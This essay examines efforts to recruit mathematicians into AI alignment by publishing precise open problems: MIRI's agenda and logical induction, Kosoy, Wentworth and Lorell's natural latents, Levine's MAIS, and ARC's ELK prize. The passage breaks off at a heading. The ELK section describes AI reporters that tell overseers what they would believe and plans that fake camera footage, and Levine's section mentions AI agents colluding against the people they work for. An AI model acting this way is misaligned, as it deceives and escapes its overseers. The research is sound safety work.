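# Publishing precise open problems to recruit researchers into AI alignment

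## How a stated problem can recruit researchers, and MIRI's attempt from 2014

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some people who work on it publish open-problem statements, which describe an unsolved problem and say what would count as a solution. They hope that an outsider (a capable researcher, such as a mathematician, who does not yet work on alignment) will read one, solve it and perhaps stay in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began doing this in earnest in 2013 and published an agenda of problems at the end of 2014. The practice continues today. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posts problem summaries for outside theorists on its Alignment Project website.

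### Why state a problem exactly

Alignment is hard to start on because many of its questions have no agreed test of success. A newcomer can spend months studying what it means for a machine to have a goal and be unable to tell whether that time was wasted. Nate Soares, who has led MIRI since 2015, wrote in November 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and admitted that he and his colleagues were still confused about how to name the alignment problem.

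When one small piece of the alignment problem is stated exactly, a mathematician can work on it without first accepting the case that AI is dangerous. Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor, made this argument in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. He wrote that many of MIRI's problems are also ordinary questions in logic, computer science or philosophy, that some can be stated without mentioning AI, and that people can do useful work on them simply because they find them interesting. A good answer also shows the person who posed the problem how the solver thinks, which is hard to learn from a CV. Muehlhauser wanted the problem descriptions and workshops to help MIRI find people to hire, introduce more researchers to the research programme, and produce some progress.

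But Muehlhauser also noted that the people who had contributed most were those who thought about the problems as alignment problems. Someone aiming to publish in a mathematics journal could work all day on a related question that was no use to alignment. The researchers MIRI most wanted often complained that its problems were not formal enough, or took more effort to understand than they wanted to put in.

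So there are four questions to ask of any attempt of this kind:

- How does anyone check an answer?
- How much must an entrant learn before trying?
- Would a solution help with alignment?
- What happens to the people who do well? (They might get a job, or a prize like the one the Alignment Research Center offered in 2022, or nothing.)

A problem can easily do well on one of these at the expense of another. For example, if someone simplifies a problem until any mathematician can check the answer, the answer may no longer matter to anyone building an AI system.

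### The agenda, the guide and the workshops

MIRI began 2014 with several open problems, one full-time researcher and hardly anyone else to work on them. Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) that MIRI therefore put most of its research programme's effort that year into attracting people, and that this was the main reason it wrote the agenda, published a study guide and funded local groups.

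In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein sorted the problems into three groups: making agents behave reliably, making them tolerate their designers' errors, and specifying what they should value. The longest part, on reliability, covered how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, choose between actions, and reason about mathematics it has not yet worked out, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. "Agent foundations" has since become the name for mathematical research on what reasoning and goal-seeking are, meant as groundwork for alignment.

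In his study guide, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares told readers they could get into the organisation either by attending a workshop or by making progress alone. He said the fastest way to begin was to read MIRI's research forum, "note the open problems people are working on, and solve one." But he warned that the forum posts could be quite opaque, since contributors wrote them for people who already shared their background. Readers were first meant to study textbooks on set theory, computability, logic and probability, and then a set of papers on their chosen topic. Professional mathematicians could skip the textbooks, but not the papers.

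The local groups were called MIRIx. Anyone could organise one, and MIRI reimbursed the expenses. A meeting could be as modest as friends reading MIRI's papers together over snacks. MIRI said openly that it supported the groups to get more people thinking about AI safety problems and to find researchers it could invite to its main workshops or hire. In the summer of 2015 it also ran six introductory three-day workshops: three on decision theory, two on reasoning about unproved mathematics and one on trusting smarter successors.

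### One problem in full: probabilities for unproved mathematics

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably say that it is a 7 with probability one tenth. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. A real reasoner can know the rules without having had time to work out the result, which MIRI calls logical uncertainty.

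The link to alignment is indirect. In comments published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher argued that any AI with general abilities will face problems where it cannot deduce every relevant fact, and will have to manage the remaining uncertainty. Predicting how such a system reasons would then require a theory of how it should reason.

In 2014 nobody could say what such a theory had to achieve. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this a major obstacle and say the usual way around it is to list desiderata, the properties a solution must have. They collected seventeen. For example, the method should be computable, and two claims that exclude each other should get probabilities that sum to at most 1, even before anyone can settle either. Each possible value of an unpredictable digit of π should get a probability of about a tenth.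 A reasoner should also expect its later opinions to be better than its present ones.

By early 2016 MIRI had one algorithm that respected known logical relations between claims and another that picked up statistical patterns, such as those in the digits. In MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), Malo Bourgon described dividing the problem this way as probably the year's most important advance, although the two methods seemed incompatible. *Logical Induction* reconciles them with a single criterion based on an imaginary stock market.

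Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which anyone may buy or sell that share. A probability of 0.75 on day n means the share costs 75 cents that day. A market, in this sense, is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.

A slow source of proofs runs alongside the market. By day n, it has produced a finite set of sentences Dₙ, and each set contains all the earlier ones. For example, Dₙ could be the set of all theorems with proofs of at most n characters.

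Traders are programs. On day n a trader sees all the prices so far and issues an order to buy some shares and sell others. The criterion covers only efficient traders, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Their orders must also change continuously as prices change. This condition is needed to handle sentences such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its orders are continuous, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

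A trader's score on day n consists of the values its cash and shares would have under each assignment of true and false that the proofs in Dₙ have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that it can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum.

The criterion then takes one line. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

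In an example adapted from the paper, a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and never changes the price. A trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 and nothing proved so far rules out the shares being worthless, so the trader's worst possible score is −$4.50. On day 10 the trader has spent $5 on ten shares that are certainly worth $10. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 up. The trader exploits the market because the score never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit. Raising the price to 99 cents would not prevent this, since the trader would still gain a cent a day forever, so the price has to approach $1.

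Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are together worth at least $10, whichever sentence is true. A reasoner that kept offering those prices would lose without limit, so a logical inductor's prices for φ and ψ must, in the limit, add up to at least $1.

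Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such source of proofs. Very roughly, they show how to find prices at which a given trader would not trade. They then merge an ever longer list of traders into one large trader and set each day's prices so that it would not trade.

A logical inductor's prices can reflect a pattern before each case has been checked. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and take longer and longer to run as its input n grows. The statement "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is then quick to write down but slow to verify. The inductor's price for the nth statement on day n still approaches $1, possibly long before the run on input n finishes. Otherwise, a trader who had spotted the pattern could keep buying cheaply.

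The algorithm meets twelve of the seventeen desiderata. Its designers aimed for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed, which is the best argument that the criterion is a natural one. The algorithm fails three desiderata: it is far too slow to use, it cannot direct its effort towards the facts that a decision depends on, and it does not become certain of a general law as confirming examples accumulate. No computable method can become certain in this way and also be consistent in the limit. The remaining two desiderata are unclear cases.

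Any competent logician can check the proofs in this answer, but whether the criterion captures good reasoning is a matter of judgement, and MIRI's earlier descriptions of the problem had not settled that question. In an online question session held by MIRI (2016), co-author Jessica Taylor said the researchers began with a vague problem, turned parts of it into formal desiderata, and eventually satisfied many of them at once. Finding the exact problem was a large part of solving it, so an outsider who waited for a finished statement would have missed most of the work.

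### How the people arrived

By MIRI's own account, its outreach brought in Scott Garrabrant, the paper's first author, though the written agenda may have had little to do with it. Garrabrant was already a visiting researcher at MIRI in 2014, and the agenda came out at the end of that year. The participant lists on MIRI's *Research Workshops* page place Garrabrant, then at UCLA, at the first introductory workshop in May 2015. Bourgon wrote that the summer's events led directly to a job offer, and MIRI's December newsletter announced the appointment. The Los Angeles MIRIx group was also involved. According to a 2016 MIRI newsletter, Evan Lloyd represented the group at a conference with an earlier paper on logical uncertainty, of which Garrabrant was the lead author. Garrabrant solved the problem as a member of MIRI's staff, and according to Bourgon, the idea for logical induction came on Garrabrant's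 walk to work.

Sam Eisenstat's path is closer to the one in the guide. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a February meeting of four people in Waterloo, Canada, who went through three readings on logical uncertainty and decision theory. In May Eisenstat attended the same workshop as Garrabrant, who proposed a conjecture there about the length of proofs. Eisenstat refuted it, and then the revised version. A counterexample, meaning a described situation in which a proposed solution fails, is easy to check and hard to fake, so it is about as good evidence of a candidate's ability as this system could produce. MIRI (2017) listed one of Eisenstat's counterexamples among his past work when it announced the hire, two years after the Waterloo meeting.

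In *Another concise open problem*, a forum post, Garrabrant left out the philosophy and gave only the mathematics. The post defines a class of fast programs that predict the bits of an infinite string. One program is defeated by another if the probability it gave to the true bits, divided by the probability the other gave them, shrinks to zero. Garrabrant then asks whether an algorithm with certain properties exists. Readers need little background beyond knowing what a Turing machine is. Garrabrant wrote it because Janos Kramar had disproved the conjecture in the previous post of this kind. That problem required no introduction to alignment, but Kramar had already had one at a MIRI workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015.

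MIRI published no running total of workshop participants, and it conceded at the start of the operations section in *2013 in Review* (2013) that it had found no numbers that tracked what it cared about. Decent figures exist only for 2013. Thirty-five researchers, nine of them with doctorates in mathematics, attended five workshops that year. Between June and December, 227 people sent in serious applications for future workshops. MIRI thought 60 of them promising, 23 attended that year, and about half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. Muehlhauser was pleased with the hiring prospects but disappointed that so little independent research had followed.

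By March 2015, around 85 people across 14 active groups had attended at least one MIRIx workshop, and MIRI sponsored 36 more MIRIx events that year. The workshops page lists 70 different people, staff included, at 13 workshops between November 2012 and August 2015. MIRI hired two research fellows in 2014 and four in 2015, all of whom had attended a workshop first. But five of the six had first attended in 2013, before the agenda existed, so they must have been drawn by the earlier, rougher problem descriptions or by the people there. Soares, one of the five, had used an earlier version of the reading list to reach the required standard.

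### After logical induction

In 2015 Soares had named five big open problems and said that serious progress on any of them within five years would be thrilling. A year later, in the same online session, Soares judged that logical induction was serious progress on two of them, maybe three. MIRI staff reported there that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought the result important and theoretically interesting, but that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found the preliminary results unimpressive and its advisers doubted that logical uncertainty had much to do with safety. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 that year, while setting out its disagreements.

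The paper did reach mathematicians. Qiaochu Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) presented it to readers of a mathematics blog, starting from the digits of π. Yuan had been to three MIRI workshops, so here too the person spreading the work already had ties to MIRI. The paper also led to new problems. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen asked how an agent can learn a logical fact and use it without its goals shifting, a question that logical induction leaves open.

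By November 2018 Soares was making a narrower claim for logical induction. Machine-learning researchers were not using it, and in his view they were not supposed to. He saw its value as "deconfusion". A few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and logical induction provided one. This is a fair description of an advance in mathematics, but readers must still take a good deal on trust to conclude that it would help alignment.

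The same post announced that most new research at MIRI would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release it. Soares explained that MIRI was in a hurry and that writing for outsiders took time. He added that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers reported thinking more freely when they did not have to worry about that. He conceded that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, and expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Agent foundations continued alongside the new work, but outsiders could not read the new problems, let alone solve one on a forum and send in the link.

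By then MIRI was also looking for a different sort of recruit. Soares wrote that the new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas the old agenda had needed a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. In a March 2019 note at the top of the study guide, MIRI told programmers to apply directly for a workshop or a job, and said they didn't need to know its research beforehand. In another note, from June 2022, it said it was hiring less. MIRI ended the MIRIx programme in 2024, while it was moving its main effort from technical research to communications and policy. It gave no reason for ending the programme.

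## Problem lists written for mathematicians: Kosoy, Wentworth and Levine

In 2018, the year MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research, Vanessa Kosoy published an alignment agenda that outsiders could still read and contribute to. John Wentworth, David Lorell and Lionel Levine have since published problems too. All four write for people who can prove theorems, but their problems require very different amounts of preparation.

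### Kosoy: guarantees for agents that learn

In an updated version, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy sets out to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, a designer could model an AI system and its surroundings and prove that the system is aligned within that model. Cryptographers similarly prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, so its users only have to worry about whether those assumptions hold, for example whether their passwords are hard to guess.

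Many of the theorems Kosoy wants are guarantees about learning. When an agent acts in an environment it does not know, its regret is how much less reward it collects than it would have with the best strategy for that environment. A regret bound is an upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in some class. If an AI has to learn what people value, its designers could use such a bound to work out whether it can learn this in a reasonable time.

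Existing regret bounds do not cover realistic environments. One reason is traps, which are irreversible actions. Suppose that in one environment action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, and that in another environment the effects are reversed. An agent cannot find out which environment it is in without risking being stuck in the bad state, so no useful regret bound covers both.

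Kosoy then shows that a difficulty remains even when traps are ruled out. One would expect an agent to learn a simple environment quickly. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and let D be the environment's diameter, which is roughly the number of steps an agent who knew the environment would need to get between the two states furthest apart. One could reasonably hope that regret after T steps grows no faster than a fixed power of K, times a fixed power of D, times T raised to a power less than one. Because the exponent on T is less than one, the average regret per step would shrink towards zero.

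The counterexample is a computer terminal with a password. The agent types 0s and 1s. If it types the right password it reaches a state with a reward of, say, 1 per step and can stay there. If it types a wrong one it gets nothing and has to start again. Take a password of 40 bits:

- K is about 40 plus a constant, because a description needs only the password and a short program.
- D is less than 80, because an agent who knew the password could finish a failed attempt and then type it correctly.
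- There are about a trillion possible passwords, and an agent who does not know the right one must try half of them on average. It loses about one unit of reward at every step of the search.

Each extra bit doubles the number of passwords but adds only 1 to K and about 2 to D. No formula built from fixed powers of K and D grows that fast, so the bound that seemed reasonable cannot hold.

The open problem is to find a guarantee weak enough for some algorithm to meet in environments with traps and passwords, but strong enough to show that the agent has learned something. Kosoy thinks the fault is in how theorists define guarantees, not in the agents. A newcomer can test a proposal on the terminal in an afternoon, but Kosoy's statement leaves open what would count as success, as was the case with logical uncertainty before MIRI had its list of desiderata.

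Kosoy's case for relevance is very broad. Kosoy argues that if an AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that people do not understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If the AI has that aspect, nobody knows why, and the AI is probably unaligned. If this is right, every basic question about agency matters, which is encouraging for a mathematician but doesn't help them choose which question to work on.

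Soares had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding more people to one programme achieves little. Kosoy disagreed, and wrote the 2023 overview partly to recruit people for problems that they could attack in parallel. But these problems require a lot of preparation. Kosoy's self-study list includes at least fifteen textbooks, on subjects from computational complexity to category theory, although it singles out particular chapters for most of them, followed by papers on reinforcement learning theory. Mathematicians will already know some of this material, but rarely all of it. Kosoy published the study list because more and more people were asking for it, and uses it when mentoring newcomers in the MATS programme.

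ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, announced a cash prize in 2022 for work on the agenda, and Kosoy hoped the overview would help entrants. It is unclear whether ALTER ever awarded the prize.

### Wentworth and Lorell: a conjecture for $500

Wentworth and Lorell tried something much smaller in April 2025. They posted one conjecture with a few definitions, and offered $500 for a proof.

The conjecture is about latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly. Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times. Call the first 500 results X₁, the last 500 X₂, and the die's bias Λ. A natural latent has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that an observer who knows Λ learns nothing about X₂ from seeing X₁. The second is redundancy, which means that an observer can learn as much about Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone as from both together. The die's bias approximately meets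 both conditions.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that model the same observations with completely different latents, and ask when one agent can express its latents in terms of the other's. This matters for alignment because an AI and a person could be two such agents. If the AI's concepts cannot be translated into human ones, it is hard to see how anyone could tell it what to care about.

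There are two versions of the definition. A stochastic natural latent has error at most ε if

- I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε (mediation),
- I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε (redundancy).

Here I(A; B | C) is the amount of information that A gives about B to someone who already knows C. A deterministic natural latent meets the same mediation condition, but the redundancy conditions become H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H(A | B) is how uncertain someone who knows B still is about A. So each set of rolls must nearly determine Λ. The exact bias of the die fails this test, because 500 rolls give very little information about its later decimal places. Rounding the bias helps, but rounding it too much violates the mediation condition.

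Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error roughly ε. They would accept 2ε or 3ε. The proof is easy when the error is zero, because the possible pairs of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks. The name of the block is a deterministic natural latent, since either variable is enough to identify it. The approximate case is difficult because the blocks blur into each other.

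Readers suggested approaches and ran numerical tests in the comments, but none finished a proof. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They had spent most of four months on it, and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty and, when it closed, decided to study the proof and improve its bound, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). After about twenty hours they found a fatal flaw in one step. With Lorell's help they built counterexamples in which that step adds an unlimited amount of error. They then tried to prove the conjecture themselves and failed. However, their computer searches never found a case where the best deterministic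 latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture in a year or two.

Seven months later, in August 2026, after about a month of working with language models, Lorell had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lorell proved that there is a constant C such that, for every pair of variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent. The first proof gave a C of 1,771. Readers using their own models reduced it to 96 and showed that it cannot be less than 1.948. The conjecture is therefore true up to a constant, but nobody has yet proved it with the factor of 2 or 3 that Wentworth and Lorell wanted.

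Lean removes most of the work of judging an answer, since it would have caught the flaw in the 2025 proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the people who posed the problem meant. In this case, a reader had separately written the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and confirmed that the proof covered that version too. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, suggests bounties that a Lean tool would judge in the same way.

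The bounty was better at producing a theorem than at finding new people. Harwood and Gillen took up natural latents as a project at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, and they note that ARIA, a British government research agency, funded Harwood's share. They already worked in the field, and $500 between two people is poor pay for months of work. One of the readers who later worked on the bound called it a fun challenge but did not think the problem was particularly important to the wider research programme. Muehlhauser saw this risk in 2013.

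### Levine: a problem for each field

Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, has been making the case to other mathematicians since at least October 2024, when Levine gave a talk on it at the Newton Institute in Cambridge. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) arranges the subject by branch of mathematics so that readers can turn to their own. It covers logic and game theory, probability, algebra, and analysis and geometry, and contains eight open problems that Levine considers accessible to a working mathematician with no experience of AI safety.

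The survey's problem in logic starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate, and Löb's theorem shows that both do. The theorem says that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. Each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates.

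A real program has to stop searching eventually. Andrew Critch published a version of the theorem for programs that look only at proofs of up to k symbols, and concluded that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine asks how large k has to be or, more exactly, how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a k-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P". A polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard formal system, would be a good answer. Levine also suggests a first step that needs no theory: program the search for two simple agents and record the smallest k at which they cooperate.

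AI agents may come to use this kind of transparency with each other, and Levine warns that they could also use it to collude against the people they work for. Existing systems are still a long way from this, but another of the eight problems is closer to current practice. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and moves the coin in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that a trained two-layer network heads right when it should head for the coin. This is open even when ε is zero and the network has width two. Anyone can check a proposed formula by training small networks, and developers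 worry about this kind of failure.

AI models wrote most of the larger collection behind the survey. One night in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems while Levine slept. Levine then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and used those that passed to start a public repository called MAIS (Math for AI Safety). When it opened, Levine described it as more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas, and called it very much a work in progress. AI models can write problem statements quickly, but a mathematician who picks one may be the first person to think hard about whether it is worth solving.

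The project's first notable result also came from a model. While checking the problem about FairBot, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July, and other researchers have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean. By mid-September a separate site, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, was publishing verdicts on solutions people had submitted to MAIS problems. It is too early to say whether these people are new to the field or will stay in it.

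Levine directs readers to courses, conferences and funders rather than offering a prize. One of the funders is UK AISI, whose Alignment Project offers grants for work on its published problems. Unlike a bounty, a grant pays for an attempt even if it fails, which matters to a mathematician who would have to give up a year of other research to try. ARIA's support for Harwood shows that even work on a bounty problem may need a grant.

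### Did neat problems ever recruit anyone?

This question came up in 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers use. In the opening post of the thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician describes colleagues who fear for their jobs now that AI can prove major theorems, and leading researchers who are joining OpenAI without having thought about the risks for five minutes.

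One participant recalled the strategy of turning alignment problems into nice little maths problems, and asked whether it had won over anyone who would have ignored the general arguments, or produced obviously useful work. Nobody in the cases so far was clearly won over this way. Eisenstat and Kramar had both been to MIRI events before they solved their problems, and Harwood and Gillen were already working on agent foundations. There is more evidence of useful work, if one counts logical induction and the theorem on natural latents, but people already close to the field did most of it.

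Some participants thought the strategy could not work, including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT on LessWrong), a co-author of *Logical Induction*. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Benson-Tilsen calls alignment "more of a philosophical / conceptual / mental-phenomenology problem" than a mathematical one, and doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts that matter. In this view, the important work is thinking about vague questions for years, and a researcher who has made a question exact enough to hand over has already done the hard part. The history of logical induction supports this. This is a reason not to expect outsiders to solve alignment on their own, but they might still do useful work on the parts that others have made exact.

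Another participant complained that many of the problems are either ill-defined or too hard. Proofs about arbitrary programs are usually intractable because programs are so varied. Other problems concern things that do not exist, such as what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, so someone has to do philosophy before there is anything to prove. A working mathematician in the thread agreed. The criticism is fair for much of agent foundations and partly applies to Kosoy's search for a better guarantee. It does not apply to the conjecture about natural latents, which was exact and turned out to be provable, or to Levine's problem about the coin.

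In reply, others suggested pointing mathematicians to Kosoy's agenda, jobs at ARC, ARIA's work on mathematical foundations, and Resolution, a new research organisation. A related worry is that too many people might crowd onto one problem. alkjash, who writes about AI risk for mathematicians, responds that AI safety is a network of connected problems rather than a single one like the Riemann hypothesis.

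The mathematician who started *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* had a more modest aim than recruitment, and thought it would be much easier to persuade colleagues not to join AI companies than to get them working on alignment. Private conversations had persuaded about twenty colleagues that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. Nobody has a comparable figure for a problem list. However, the twenty already knew and trusted the person talking to them, and changing an opinion is a much smaller step than changing research fields.

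Some mathematicians are taking that larger step. One commenter in the thread was leaving a postdoctoral post in mathematical physics to work on AI safety. The most prominent case is Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026 and, according to the thread, left to do safety work at OpenAI. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who calls the move the real story that headlines about AI and mathematics keep leaving out. There is no sign that a problem list prompted Tsimerman's move. Levine thanks Tsimerman for inspiring conversations, so the two had been in touch, but the thanks are for help with the survey and don't explain why Tsimerman changed jobs.

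## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge report and its 2022 prize

Levine offers a choice of problems and no prize. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit then headed by Paul Christiano, had earlier published a long report on a single problem, and soon afterwards opened a contest in which it awarded $274,000. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the ARC report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

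### A diamond in a vault

In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and so many locks, traps and other devices that its owner cannot operate them all. The AI's central component is a predictor, a neural network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

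The video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the owner, who cannot follow the actions, would see a diamond and approve. But the predictor could predict this video only by calculating internally what would happen to the camera. ARC wants to extract this latent knowledge.

The proposed tool is a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" If the answers were truthful, the owner could reject any plan for which the answer was "no", without understanding how the trick worked.

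People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy cases, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant, and hope that it also answers hard questions truthfully. This training could produce at least two different reporters. A direct translator would translate the predictor's latent knowledge into human terms, while a human simulator would give the answer a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions.

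| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake video | No | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the human ones. On the training data, both reporters always give the human answer, so they have the same loss and training does not favour the truthful one. If the human labellers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

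To make this more exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator computes the human's variable from the predictor's. The human simulator copies only the video and the actions, and fills in everything else by reasoning as the human would. No real network is this tidy, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that a good strategy should at least work in this case.

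### The builder and the breaker

ARC treats the research as a game between two players. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. The strategy fails if the builder cannot show that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

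Most of the report consists of rounds that the builder loses. In one, the builder proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool a colleague who is watching, and then supply the correct answers for training. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that the colleague overlooks. The colleague sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the colleague gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks for all 100 weaknesses. It answers every question correctly in training but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

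The builder then stops trying to improve the data and adds a penalty to the loss. Since both reporters fit the data equally well, training should produce whichever has the lower penalty. One idea is to penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator only needs something like a dictionary. But that dictionary may keep growing as the predictor gets larger, while the human simulator stays the same size. If so, the human simulator is the simpler of the two for a large enough predictor.

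Another idea is to penalise the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The theft happens before the video ends, so a truthful reporter should be able to answer early, while a human simulator, which reports what the owner will believe, has to wait for the footage. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera so well that nobody could notice, and steals the diamond only if that works. Once the camera is rigged, the owner will believe the diamond is safe whatever happens next, but it is not yet settled whether the robber will take it. The human simulator can therefore answer before the truthful reporter.

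The breaker's world can be unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend this worst-case standard because a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also point out that they can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. They admit that they have no formal definition of what a model "knows", so they count only clear-cut failures, in which a model answers a simple question wrongly while correctly predicting things that depend on the right answer. An outsider can therefore follow each counterexample, but unlike with Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture, there is no theorem to check at the end.

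### The rules and the results

The contest ran until 15 February 2022. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an entry would earn $5,000 if it survived every counterexample published so far, even if it did not solve ELK. A proposal could win $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

ARC listed nine features of the world that an entry had to cope with, all at once, unless the entrant could show that some of them were impossible. They come down to the following:

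- Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be as complicated as the breaker likes, and take as much computation.
- The human's model of the world is far simpler than the predictor's, and simulating human reasoning is cheap.
- The predictor's model, though huge, may have a very short description, in the way that a few physical laws govern an enormous number of atoms.
- A reporter can sometimes work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true.
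- Some tampering looks innocent, no later action exposes it, and it has nothing recognisable in common with tampering that people would catch.

Entrants could email a rough outline and, if ARC had time, hear whether it was on track. ARC also invited questions in public, "no matter how 'dumb' they are".

The contest received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The average full prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000. ARC was pleased by the number and quality of the entries, some of which contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how much entrants would converge on the same ideas. ARC also acknowledged that it made many fuzzy judgement calls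 and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, proposed one of the less common ideas, which was to penalise sudden jumps in the answers across a series of similar cases. In his example, a thief commits a series of robberies by putting a screen showing a fake video in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The direct translator's answers barely change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, whereas the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes the world it describes, so the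 direct translator's answers would jump too.

### One popular idea, broken twice

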